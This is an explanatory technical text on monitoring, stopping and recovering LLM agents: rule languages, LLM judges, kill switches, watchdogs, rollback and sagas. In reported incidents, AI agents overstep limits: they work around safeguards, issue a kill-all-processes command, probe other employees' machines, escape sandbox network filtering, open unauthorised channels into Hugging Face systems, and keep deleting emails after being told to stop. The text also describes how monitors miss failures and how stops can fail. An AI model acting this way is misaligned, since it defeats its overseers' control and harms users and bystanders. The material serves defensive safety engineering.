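Written rules are the least resource-intensive way to check content. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the conditions under which it applies) and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send 100 dollars to Bob, the user's son, but the agent might choose a different Bob from the contact list.

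```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The harness runs the check just before any transfer. The check is an ordinary function that the developer writes or a language model generates. The exclamation mark means "not", so if the recipient is not a family member, the agent must wait for the user's approval. A rule can also end the run, carry out a preset action or make the model reconsider. For the Lisbon agent, a developer could write a rule that requires the user's approval before any change to the spending limit.

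Wang, Poskitt and Sun gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). Two kinds of instruction produced 58 of the unflagged programs, and these did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. Without those two kinds, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 17% of them harmless, even though every instruction in the test was risky.

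Among simulated household tasks, the rules stopped every hazardous one, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The share of safe tasks the agent completed fell only from 59% to 54%. But the researchers had written the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of its risks, so this result shows that rules can block dangers their author already knows about. A fairer test used rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote after seeing a tenth of the scenarios. Those rules caught 87% of the risky code and 71% of the household hazards in the remaining scenarios.

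### Predicting an unsafe state

Some dangers build up over several steps that are each harmless, and a rule that triggers only on a violation acts too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The robot turns on the stove to make dinner, then goes to fetch a parcel from the porch. Each action is reasonable alone, but together they risk leaving the stove unattended for too long.

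ProbGuard describes each moment by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, here whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often the robot moved from each state to every other state in recorded runs. It uses these counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the chances of the next state depend only on the current one. ProbGuard then calculates the probability that the run will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold *θ*.

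Suppose that when the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen, it finishes cooking with probability 0.7 and leaves the room with probability 0.3. Once outside, it returns in time with probability 0.6 and stays away too long with probability 0.4. If *x* is the chance of staying safe from the kitchen, then

*x* = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 × *x*,

which gives *x* ≈ 0.85. Once the robot has left, its chance of staying safe is 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.51. With *θ* = 0.9, the monitor intervenes as soon as the stove is on. With *θ* = 0.7, it intervenes when the robot leaves the kitchen, and with *θ* = 0.5, it does nothing until the ten minutes are over.

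ProbGuard's developers tested several thresholds on household tasks, with an agent built on GPT-4o mini.

| Response when the chance of staying safe is too low | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 41% | 59% |
| Stop, *θ* = 0.3 | 29% | 49% |
| Stop, *θ* = 0.5 | 21% | 41% |
| Stop, *θ* = 0.7 | 5% | 20% |
| Stop, *θ* = 0.9 | 3% | 10% |
| Warn the agent and continue, *θ* = 0.9 | 14% | 48% |

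The strictest monitor reduced unsafe runs by 38 percentage points, but it also reduced completed tasks by 49 points. Warning the agent instead of stopping it preserved most of the completed tasks but left five times as many unsafe runs at the same threshold.

The trade-off was just as sharp in a test on driving software, which does not use a language model. With *θ* = 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives, but its average warning before a violation ranged across seven scenarios from 0.01 seconds, which is too short to prevent anything, to 15.8 seconds. The false alarm rate rose to 75% at *θ* = 0.5 and 100% at *θ* = 0.7.

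These estimates also rest on little data. They came from 30 recorded runs per task, but ProbGuard's statistical guarantee requires at least 530 for the household tasks. ProbGuard can predict only the dangers that its questions describe, so it would catch the Lisbon agent's change to the spending limit only if someone had included a question about that limit.

### A judge that reads the run so far

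An LLM judge reads the request and the agent's steps and decides whether the run is still on course, without needing a list of dangers. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, AgentForesight-7B, to do this after every step, with no access to later steps. It outputs either a decision to continue or an alarm that names the mistaken step and the agent responsible.

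Their training data is AFTraj-2K, which Dubey also used to test the telemetry monitor. In the first stage, the judge sees pairs of histories that differ by one turn. The shorter history ends just before the decisive error, so the right answer is to continue. The longer one includes the error, so the right answer is to raise an alarm. The second stage rewards the judge for naming a step close to the one where the error occurred.

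On runs not used in training, AgentForesight-7B flagged 2.4% of the safe runs and identified the exact step of the error in 59.5% of the failed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger general model, identified the right step in 54.0% of the failed runs but also flagged 43.2% of the safe ones. AgentForesight-7B scored 66.4 out of 100 on Exact-F1, which combines missed and misplaced alarms, and DeepSeek scored 46.6. Dubey's telemetry monitor caught under 5% of the failures in this collection when false alarms were limited to 5%, so reading the content made a large difference.

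The 2.4% is probably lower than a developer would see in practice, because Zhang and colleagues removed any successful run that contained an invalid tool call or a turn that another language model considered off course. Real healthy runs include mistakes that the agent later corrects, and a judge could easily flag those. AgentForesight-7B also had the advantage of being trained on the same kinds of run it was tested on. Its lead shrank on the tasks closest to ordinary agent work, such as web research, where it scored 48.7 and DeepSeek scored 41.8.

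One of these research runs shows how the monitors' errors differ. A search agent returned the town of Horwich when the correct answer was Bolton, and the managing agent accepted it. AgentForesight-7B raised an alarm and identified the search agent as the source of the error. Gemini 3 Flash flagged the manager's plan before anything had gone wrong, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro read the whole run and labeled it safe.

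### How accurate are judges that nobody trained for the job?

Most developers would simply prompt an existing model to act as the judge. Dubey had assumed that such a judge would detect 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of healthy cases. When he tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 161 prompts, it detected 54.8% of failures and wrongly flagged 5.2% of healthy cases. Both assumed values lie outside the 95% confidence intervals, which run from 44% to 65% for detection and from just above 2% to 13% for false alarms.

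The average combines very different detection rates for different kinds of failure. The judge caught all 21 cases in which the agent's goal had changed, but only 18% of those with corrupted content. Anyone can spot a changed goal by comparing the agent's steps with the request, but corrupted content often looks like any other content, and the judge has the same text as the agent.

A newer test shows that a judge's ability to detect faults depends on what it reads. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer support desk and produced 100 correct runs and 300 with one inserted fault each. One judge, the open model Qwen2.5 14B, read only the customer's request and the final reply. Four kinds of fault, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, left the reply unchanged. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the fault. It flagged the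 correct versions exactly as often because its input was identical, so its flags gave no information about whether a run contained one of these faults.

When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones. But it still caught only 18% of the runs in which the agent had added an invented promise to its reply. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged every correct run. A developer should therefore test a judge on correct runs as well as faulty ones. With only 100 correct runs tested, the larger model's actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, almost half of its alarms would be false.

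Both of Mohammadi's models date from 2024. More recent evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose auto mode uses a model-based classifier to approve tool calls that would otherwise need the user's permission. The incidents behind it involved what Anthropic describes as overeager agents, including one that misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote code repository. According to gu-log (2026), Anthropic's evaluation found that the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. Its first stage alone missed 6.6% of those actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls.

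If a judge needlessly blocks 0.4% of calls and its errors are independent, a healthy run of 200 checked calls has a 1 − 0.996<sup>200</sup> ≈ 55% chance of at least one needless block. Errors probably cluster in certain tasks, so the true figure would be lower, but a per-call rate always understates the share of runs that a judge interrupts.

The classifier did much worse when the user's wishes were unclear. If a user asks for old branches to be cleaned up without saying which ones are old, a monitor has little to compare a deletion with. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with 128 scenarios, including branch cleanup, that varied how precisely the user had named the target and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that should have been blocked and stopped 20% of the acceptable ones. Some actions never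 reached the classifier, but it also missed 70% of the harmful ones that did. Claude Opus supplied the labels, with some human checking, and reasonable people might dispute some of them.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a case in which checks on single actions were not enough. During limited internal use, a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

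In one task, the model was told to improve the training of a small language model and to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the model followed them and published its work there. Submitting code to GitHub is routine for a coding agent, and it was wrong here only because of the earlier instruction. In this and other cases, the model also worked around safeguards.

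OpenAI paused internal use of the model, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops, looking for signs that the model is breaking a user's constraint or crossing a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

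To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no numbers, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. The test also used known incidents, so it is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch failures nobody has seen yet.

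One of the misses began with an ordinary fault. Many of the model's file searches had got stuck, and every shell command it tried hung. The model then issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran. In another miss, the model found that a resource had disappeared and began exploring other machines without a good reason, including some that belonged to other employees.

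The low rating fits the kill command's actual effects better than its possible ones. The command could have ended unrelated work and any watchdog running on the same machine under the same permissions. The model was apparently trying to recover from the hang, so its goal would not have looked suspicious. A written rule that blocks commands aimed at every process would have been more reliable here than a monitor that judges the model's intentions.

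OpenAI restored limited access after the test and reported no serious breach over the next several weeks. It had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards conservative, and has since tuned them to interrupt users less often without weakening protection. It does not publish a false alarm rate from before or after the tuning.

Needless interruptions also weaken the safeguard, because it depends on a person taking each alarm seriously. Hyrax reports a test by Anthropic in which people approved or blocked an agent's commands. They caught 13.6% of 1,053 dangerous commands, while the auto mode classifier caught 89%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt* describes a detector that reads whole sessions for signs that a user is misusing an agent. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions, found that 561 (92%) were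 authorised work, such as security reviews and permission checks, and confirmed misuse in 21. A user who had to answer alarms with so many false positives would soon start letting the agent continue without checking.

### Cost, delay and shared errors

Written rules take milliseconds to check. A judge that rereads the whole run after every step reads about as many tokens as the agent does. In the earlier example, where each turn adds 2,000 tokens, that is 10.1 million tokens over 100 turns. Reading the run every tenth turn takes 1.1 million, but the judge may detect an error up to nine turns late. A check on every call can use fewer tokens if it reads only part of the run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the classifier adds a small number of tokens per tool call.

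Another way to save money is to let a telemetry monitor decide when to call the judge. In Dubey's simulations, using the judge with 90% detection, this found 82% of the failures that a judge at every step would have found, with 8% of the calls. With the measured accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the number of calls stayed low but the share of failures found fell to 43%. Even a better judge would miss failures with normal telemetry, such as the Lisbon agent's change to its spending limit, because the monitor would never call it. The harness should also call the judge before any action that is expensive or hard to undo, whatever the telemetry shows.

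A judge that reports after the action can limit further damage but can't prevent the first harm. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission to GitHub, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. An older OpenAI monitor for internal coding agents has the same limitation. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months, produced about 1,000 moderate alerts, and flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but reviewed the agents' actions only afterwards. Checking each action before it runs makes the agent wait for every verdict, which is acceptable for a payment but would be tedious for each of a hundred file reads.

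Errors that the judge and the agent share are the hardest to remove. If both use the same model, they may misread an instruction in the same way. Asking the judge several times doesn't help much. Mohammadi found that a majority vote over three answers from the same model caught no more faults than a single answer. A judge from another developer may make different mistakes, but if it reads only the agent's context, it will probably accept the hotel tool's false price of $80, just as the agent did.

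## How is an agent stopped, and what keeps the stop from failing?

In September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI exploited weak network filtering in its sandbox (the isolated environment where it ran) to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. Most of the delay came after the alert, so a better monitor would not have helped much.

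### Ways to stop, from mildest to most forceful

| Method | What stops | What continues | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent to finish | Only what the model chooses to stop | Everything else | Little, if the agent complies |
| Pause before the next tool call | New tool calls | Calls in progress and outside deadlines | Time, and any booking hold that expires |
| Withdraw credentials | New calls that need those credentials | Local work and requests that a service has already accepted | The agent's ability to clean up |
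| Cut off model output | New decisions by the model | The harness, and any scripts the agent has started | The rest of the model's plan |
| End the process | The harness | Detached programs and jobs on other machines | Anything the harness hasn't saved |
| Isolate the network | Traffic to and from the machine | Local programs and outside jobs already under way | Telemetry and confirmations from outside services |

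Asking an agent to stop lets it clean up first, such as by releasing an unpaid hotel hold. But it relies on the model, which may be the part that is failing. AI Productivity recounts how an AI safety director at Meta watched from her phone as an agent deleted 200 of her emails. She typed three orders to stop, but the agent kept deleting until she ran to her computer and killed it there. The agent later said it had received the orders and violated them. This is weak evidence of what happened, because by then the orders were in its context whether or not the model had read them in time. A stop button should therefore act directly on the harness, without going through the model.

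Pausing stops an agent with the least loss, because the harness keeps the context and can resume the run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Control Channel* documents the commands for controlling tests in Inspect, the institute's software for evaluating AI systems. An operator can "drain" a task, which lets test samples in progress finish but starts no new ones. Pausing the task also prevents new samples from starting, and an extra option holds those already in progress. Cancelling ends the task.

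Withdrawing an agent's credentials works even when nobody can reach the machine it runs on. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a broadly similar commercial product, MuleSoft's "Agent Kill Switch", which targets the resources an agent needs. Some services check a key only when a session begins, so an open session may continue after the key is withdrawn. The Lisbon agent would also be unable to cancel a room it had just booked, so the developer should keep a separate key for cancellations.

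Cutting off model output does not stop programs that the agent has already started and that no longer need the model. If one of them is a script that emails 500 people, it will still send every email. Ending the harness process may not stop the script either, if the agent started it as an independent program. Disconnecting the machine from the network would keep the emails from leaving, but it would also cut off the telemetry that shows the operator what the machine is doing.

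All of these methods except physically disconnecting the machine depend on software or hardware carrying out the stop command. In TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Richard Ho, then OpenAI's head of hardware, argues that safety software is designed on the assumption that the hardware beneath it is secure. He wants kill switches built into the hardware of AI clusters. These switches would protect against an agent that had taken control of the operating system, which is a much rarer problem than an agent stuck in a loop.

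### Where can a run safely stop?

A safe state is one the system can stay in without causing harm, even if nobody acts on it. In terms of Wang and colleagues' specification, the conditions in I hold and will continue to hold if the agent does nothing more. A lift with its brakes on is in a safe state. An aircraft in flight cannot reach a safe state by switching off its engines, so its pilot has to land first.

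The Lisbon agent is in a safe state while it is only comparing prices, when it has placed free holds that expire by themselves, or when it has booked both the flight and the room. It isn't safe after it has paid for a non-refundable flight but before it has found a room. A coding agent that works on its own copy of a project can usually stop at any time, because nobody depends on that copy.

Database migrations show why halting halfway can be worse than finishing. Suppose an agent starts a script that converts a million prices from dollars to cents by multiplying each by 100, working in batches. A watchdog kills the script after 600,000 rows. An 80-dollar room now appears as 8,000 if the script reached it and as 80 if it didn't, and the table doesn't record which rows were converted. Software that expects dollars will overcharge for the converted rows, and software that expects cents will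 undercharge for the rest. Running the script again from the start would turn 8,000 into 800,000. If the conversion was correct, letting the script run for two more minutes would have prevented these errors.

A database transaction can prevent the problem by grouping changes so that the database applies either all of them or none. A script killed partway then leaves the old prices in place. If a migration is too large for one transaction or involves several databases, the script can write the new prices to a separate column and switch the software over only once the column is complete. A stop before the switch does no harm because nothing reads the new column yet.

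The developer can mark in advance which operations the harness shouldn't interrupt and give each a deadline. When a stop order arrives during the price conversion, the harness immediately blocks all new tool calls but gives the script up to five minutes to finish, then ends it. The agent must not be able to mark more operations or extend a deadline, or a malfunctioning run could postpone its own stop. An operator also needs a way to override the deadline. If the script is deleting the wrong customers' records, for example, stopping it partway does less damage than letting it finish.

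### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* introduced a central system that tracks and stops model workloads across the company's research infrastructure. The system covers evaluations, data processing and training runs in which agents practise tasks. About two months earlier, OpenAI had told two members of the US House of Representatives that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026).

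Control Room stops a job by cutting off its model output. OpenAI requires any research job that involves agents to have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe to run. Before a job begins, its code requests a job identifier. Whenever the job needs model output, it sends the identifier to an inference engine, the software that runs the model on graphics processors. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission before producing any output.

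A person or a monitoring system stops the job by sending its identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. Every engine then rejects the job's requests to any model. A job that uses four models on 50 engines therefore needs only one stop order.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI put the stop in the few shared inference paths that nearly all research output passes through, rather than in each job's own code, because many different researchers write that code and change it often. A bug in an experiment can then break the experiment without breaking the stop. Any such checkpoint can't stop an engine that bypasses it. Diario TI reports that OpenAI continuously searches its systems for engines that someone has started without Control Room or with the check disabled.

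The stop isn't immediate. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes OpenAI's definition of the time limit, which runs from when Control Room receives the order until "further progress is no longer possible". The delay occurs because the system caches recent permissions and briefly reuses them to handle the volume of requests, so a job can continue on a permission that Control Room granted just before the order. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

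ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that the job's own code keeps running after the stop. The code can keep requesting output, but the engines reject these requests. If the model wrote a tool call just before the cut-off, however, the code may still carry it out. Control Room also can't undo what the agent has already done; that requires separate repair work.

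Control Room also does not cover the systems that serve OpenAI's customers. OpenAI says those systems are more centralised and that it can already take models down quickly on them, but Diario TI notes that OpenAI gives no times. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used Control Room. The 35-second figure is therefore OpenAI's own claim about Control Room's design.

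### What can an agent do before it stops?

If an agent takes *r* actions per second and stops *t* seconds after the order to stop, it can take up to *r* × *t* actions in that time. At two actions per second, a 35-second delay allows up to 70 actions. An agent that waits five seconds for the model before each action would take only seven. If one job runs 100 agents, each taking two actions per second, they could take 7,000 actions in total.

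The same calculation shows how little of the delay in September came from the kind of step that Control Room speeds up.

| Delay | Duration | Actions at two per second |
|---|---|---|
| Until the monitor's alert | Up to 15 minutes | 1,800 |
| From the alert to the start of the review | 3 minutes | 360 |
| From the alert to the manual stop | 2.5 hours | 18,000 |
| From a stop order to the end of output in Control Room | Up to 35 seconds | 70 |

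The action counts are illustrative, since OpenAI's agent may have worked much more slowly. The durations are real, and the longest is the one in the title of Stan (2026), *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. At the assumed speed, reaching the decision one minute sooner would prevent 120 actions per agent, while eliminating Control Room's delay would prevent at most 70.

Teams can avoid most of the delay by deciding in advance what happens when nobody is sure. OpenAI described such a rule in August 2026. It expects the responding teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a flag is a false alarm. In the September incident, uncertainty instead led to the run continuing for hours. A rule that people have to remember and apply is still slower than an automatic one, and an agent working at the same speed could take 3,600 actions in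 30 minutes. If an agent can spend money or change a live database, it is better to pause first and investigate afterwards. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model already works this way, since it can pause a session until the user has reviewed it.

### Keeping the watchdog independent

A watchdog should run as its own process, preferably on another machine, with credentials that the agent can't use or revoke. OpenAI's long-running model issued a kill command that IT Brief New Zealand identifies as `kill -9 -1`, which sends a signal that a program can't block or delay. If the command had run, it wouldn't have stopped a watchdog on another pod (a group of programs that share resources), or one on the same pod under an account that the model couldn't control.

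The watchdog should also have only the permissions it needs to read the run's records and stop the run. If it shared the agent's other permissions, such as booking hotels, a fault in the watchdog or an attacker who took it over could do as much damage as the agent.

A watchdog can crash, and a crashed watchdog is as silent as one watching a healthy run. It therefore needs its own heartbeat. This can be a lease, which lets the harness run tool calls but expires unless the watchdog renews it. Suppose each lease lasts 30 seconds and the watchdog renews it every 10 seconds. If the watchdog crashes, the agent loses permission within 30 seconds, even if nobody notices the crash. If one renewal message is lost, the next arrives before the lease expires, so the run continues.

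Missing data should trigger an alarm for the same reason. Dubey's CUSUM monitor adds up the surprise in each recorded step. If the agent's logging breaks, the sum stops changing and the monitor never raises an alarm. Replacing the missing values with zeros would be worse, because each zero would lower the sum and make the run look healthier. The harness can number every step so that the watchdog can detect gaps, and the watchdog can raise an alarm if no record arrives within the longest time a step should take.

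Separate processes can still fail together if they depend on the same thing. For example, an LLM judge may share an account with the agent it watches, and that account may allow a fixed number of model calls per minute. A looping agent could use up those calls and leave the judge unable to respond when it is needed, so the judge needs its own allowance. Similarly, a stop order needs its own route, because one that joins the same queue as the agent's tool calls will wait behind the calls already there.

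### Fail closed or fail open?

When the safeguard is down, the harness can block the agent's actions (fail closed) or allow them (fail open). Control Room fails closed, so if a bug or tampering stops the service, engines reject every request until it is working again. At the time of the announcement, this applied to all research jobs that used frontier models, and Diario TI reports that OpenAI expected to extend it to its other research jobs within days.

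A safeguard that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. Failing closed stops every agent that depends on it during that time, while failing open lets them keep working unprotected. The outages may not be random, either. If an agent or an attacker can crash the safeguard, failing open lets them remove the protection whenever they want.

A few hours' delay does little harm to most research jobs, so failing closed makes sense for them. It is harder to justify for an agent that keeps a hospital's computer network running, where a sudden halt may be more dangerous than continuing without the safeguard. The harness can also decide by type of action. While the watchdog is down, the Lisbon agent could continue to search for hotels but not pay for one. The developer should make the choice explicitly, because code that catches an error from the safeguard and then continues fails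 open, even if its author never considered the question.

If a permission to run is cached for 30 seconds, healthy runs can continue through a ten-second outage of the safeguard, but a stop may take up to 30 seconds to take effect. Removing the cache eliminates that delay, but the same outage would then interrupt every run in a fail-closed system, so the safeguard must almost never be unavailable.

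### A simple controller in reserve

Some systems can't be switched off safely, so a backup has to take over. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in 2001, a complex controller runs the system as long as it stays within safe limits. If the system gets too close to those limits, a switch hands control to a simpler controller. This one performs less well, but engineers can verify that it keeps the system safe.

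The switch must hand control to the simple controller before the system reaches its limit, because the simple controller needs time to act. Suppose an AI controller fills a tank that must never hold more than 1,000 litres, and the pump adds up to 5 litres per second. The switch checks the level every 2 seconds, and the simple controller only closes a valve, which takes 10 seconds. In the worst case, the level crosses the switching threshold just after a check, so water flows in for another 12 seconds and adds 5 × 12 = 60 litres. The switch should therefore act at 1,000 − 60 = 940 litres.

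In this design, engineers only have to verify the valve, the switching rule and the pump's maximum rate. Once they have, the tank can't overflow, however badly the AI controller behaves. This is attractive for agents built on language models, because nobody can verify everything such a model might do.

An equivalent of the valve is harder to find for an agent. For the Lisbon trip, the simple controller could be a short program that releases every unpaid hold and sends the user a list of what is booked. That program can restore a safe state if the agent has only placed holds, but not after a non-refundable purchase, so the switch has to act before the payment. The agent can search and place holds freely, but it needs separate approval to pay. An email has no equivalent of a hold unless the harness delays sending it.

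*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* proposes a supervision layer based partly on this idea. The layer compares the agent's actions with its stated intentions, records the run's state outside the model, and can forcibly end the run. In a simulation on recorded runs, it intercepted the violations observed in the study and raised no false alarms on harmless cases. However, the study had only one harmless task, and the researchers designed the layer after seeing the failures, so these results are weak evidence of how it would handle new ones. Forced termination also provides only half of Simplex, because it takes control away from the agent without handing it to anything that could return the system to a safe state.

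### Subagents, queues and restarts

Stopping an agent may not stop the work it has started elsewhere, such as subagents, queued jobs or tasks scheduled for the next morning. Each of these should carry the identifier of the run that created it, so that one command can stop them all. Control Room's identifier allows this for model output within a job. It can't stop a queued job that needs no model, such as a bank transfer due at midnight, which somebody has to cancel at the bank.

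To stop a run that uses subagents, the operator should first block new starts, then stop the main agent and its subagents, then clear the queues, and finally check for anything that started in the meantime. If the operator kills the subagents one by one while the main agent is still running, the main agent may treat each termination as an ordinary failure and start a replacement.

Ordinary fault tolerance can also undo a stop. Many servers run a program that restarts any process that stops, to recover from crashes, but it also restarts an agent that a watchdog has just stopped. The harness should save the stop order where a restarted process will read it before doing anything else. In business software, triggers can also restart a stopped agent. ServiceNow's community guidance describes a switch that stops agents' running plans and explains how to disable the triggers too, so that an agent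 doesn't start again during an investigation.

Agents can also pass work to each other in ways their developer never planned. CIOL reports that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's security tests set up unauthorised communication channels and got into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If agents share a message board, the others may still follow instructions that a stopped agent left there. When an operator can't tell which agents have read them, the safe choice is to pause the whole group, including the healthy agents. Broad pauses delay useful work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its newest models for two weeks.

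### Runs that no monitor reads

An automatic stop depends on an alarm, so it can't halt a run that no monitor reads. If a monitor reads 80% of runs and recognises half of the bad ones it reads, it raises an alarm on 40% of all bad runs, provided that unread runs are no more likely to go wrong than the rest. They may well be more likely to, since they are often runs that somebody set up in an unusual way.

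In August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its model Sol. For Astra, a newer model that it thought might have critical hacking abilities, it required monitoring of all tool use. These rules left out ordinary internal use of Sol with tools, and all tool use by models weaker than Sol. Control Room can stop any research job that requests model output, including jobs without a monitor, but in those a person has to notice the problem first.

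Monitoring requires extra computing, which is one reason not to monitor everything. OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20% to the inference computing of monitored runs, with large differences between workloads. Because the percentage applies only to monitored runs, we can't infer from it what share of all runs OpenAI monitors.

A monitor that reads everything would still miss some failures. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten monitoring trials. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks every time, missed 20 every time, and caught the other 12 only some of the time. Running the same monitor more often could help with those 12, but probably not with the 20 it always missed. The research organisation METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic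 has since fixed. A developer can't rely on an alarm to stop runs that the monitor misses, but spending caps, narrow credentials and a fixed time limit still apply to them because these limits don't depend on detecting a problem.

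## Can a failing run be repaired or resumed?

After a watchdog stops the Lisbon agent, the user may still want the trip. Someone has to decide whether the agent can continue from where it stopped, go back to an earlier point or start again, and what to do about the bookings it has already made.

### Checkpoint and rollback

A harness can save a checkpoint after each step. The checkpoint typically holds the agent's context, its notes, its step count and copies of any files it has changed. To roll back, the harness replaces the current state with an earlier checkpoint and lets the model continue from there. If the false arrival date entered the context at step 6, the harness can restore the state from step 5, which doesn't contain the date.

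However, a rollback doesn't undo actions in outside systems. Suppose the agent paid for a hotel room at step 8 and emailed the itinerary to the user's manager at step 9. After a rollback, the payment and the email still stand, but the restored context has no record of them, so the agent will probably repeat both. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 security analysis of five agent frameworks that demonstrated a double payment after a rollback.

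One remedy is to record outside actions in a log that rollback doesn't erase. If the restored agent asks for a booking that is already in the log, the harness returns the recorded result instead of sending the hotel another request. Another remedy is to delay the actions. Wang and colleagues describe Cordon, a system that holds outgoing actions in a queue and checks them as a group before releasing them. A rollback before the release only has to empty the queue. Delaying works for an email, but not for a booking whose confirmation number the agent needs for its next step.

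### Compensation and sagas

When an action has already taken effect, the harness can sometimes offset it with a new one, such as a refund for a payment. Engineers call this compensation. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem turned it into a general pattern in *Sagas* (1987). A saga divides a long job into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairs each step with a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, usually in reverse order.

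Suppose the Lisbon agent also has to register the user for the conference, and tries to do this last.

| Step | Action | Outcome | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy a flight for 600 dollars | Succeeds | Cancel it, for a fee of 60 dollars |
| 2 | Book a hotel room | Succeeds | Cancel it free of charge |
| 3 | Register for the conference | Fails because the conference is full | None needed |

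The harness cancels the bookings in reverse order, first the hotel and then the flight. This order matters when a later booking depends on an earlier one, for example if the hotel gives a discount to the airline's passengers. The user is left with no unwanted bookings but has lost 60 dollars, so compensation has not restored the original state. Registering for the conference first would have avoided the loss.

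Some actions cannot be fully compensated for. The agent can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the manager may have already acted on the first message. Compensation can also fail, for instance when the airline's service is down, so the harness must record which cancellations it has completed and retry the others or hand them to a person. Planarian, another system that Wang and colleagues describe, records a compensating action for each remote change and runs them during a rollback.

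A saga also needs to know whether a step failed, and a timeout leaves that unclear, as with the payment whose confirmation was lost.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key makes it safe to retry a request after a timeout. The service stores the key with the result and returns that result if it receives the key again, so the harness can resend the request until it gets a reply.

An agent can duplicate an action even if it checks before retrying. Suppose a hotel's server is slow and a booking request times out. The agent looks up its bookings, finds none and books again, and then the first request goes through. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services such as billing and email. When a request had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the strongest models almost always checked first and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. The same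 models duplicated it in 56% of runs when the request was still in progress.

Waiting longer helps only if the service guarantees a time limit. If a booking takes effect within 90 seconds or never, and the list of bookings can be 120 seconds out of date, the agent can wait 210 seconds and then trust the list. Li notes that few services publish such a limit, and proves that without one, checking alone can't prevent every duplicate. An agent that eventually retries a lost request will also retry one that takes longer than the agent waits, because the two look the same until the slow one takes effect.

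When Li changed the services so that every action accepted a key, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it for the retry. The agents' own reports were little help in finding duplicates, since the agent reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs that contained one.

If the harness computes the key from the text of the request, the key also changes whenever the model words the retry differently, as in the earlier card payment example. The same method can make the hotel treat a second request as a repeat of the first when two colleagues need identical rooms.

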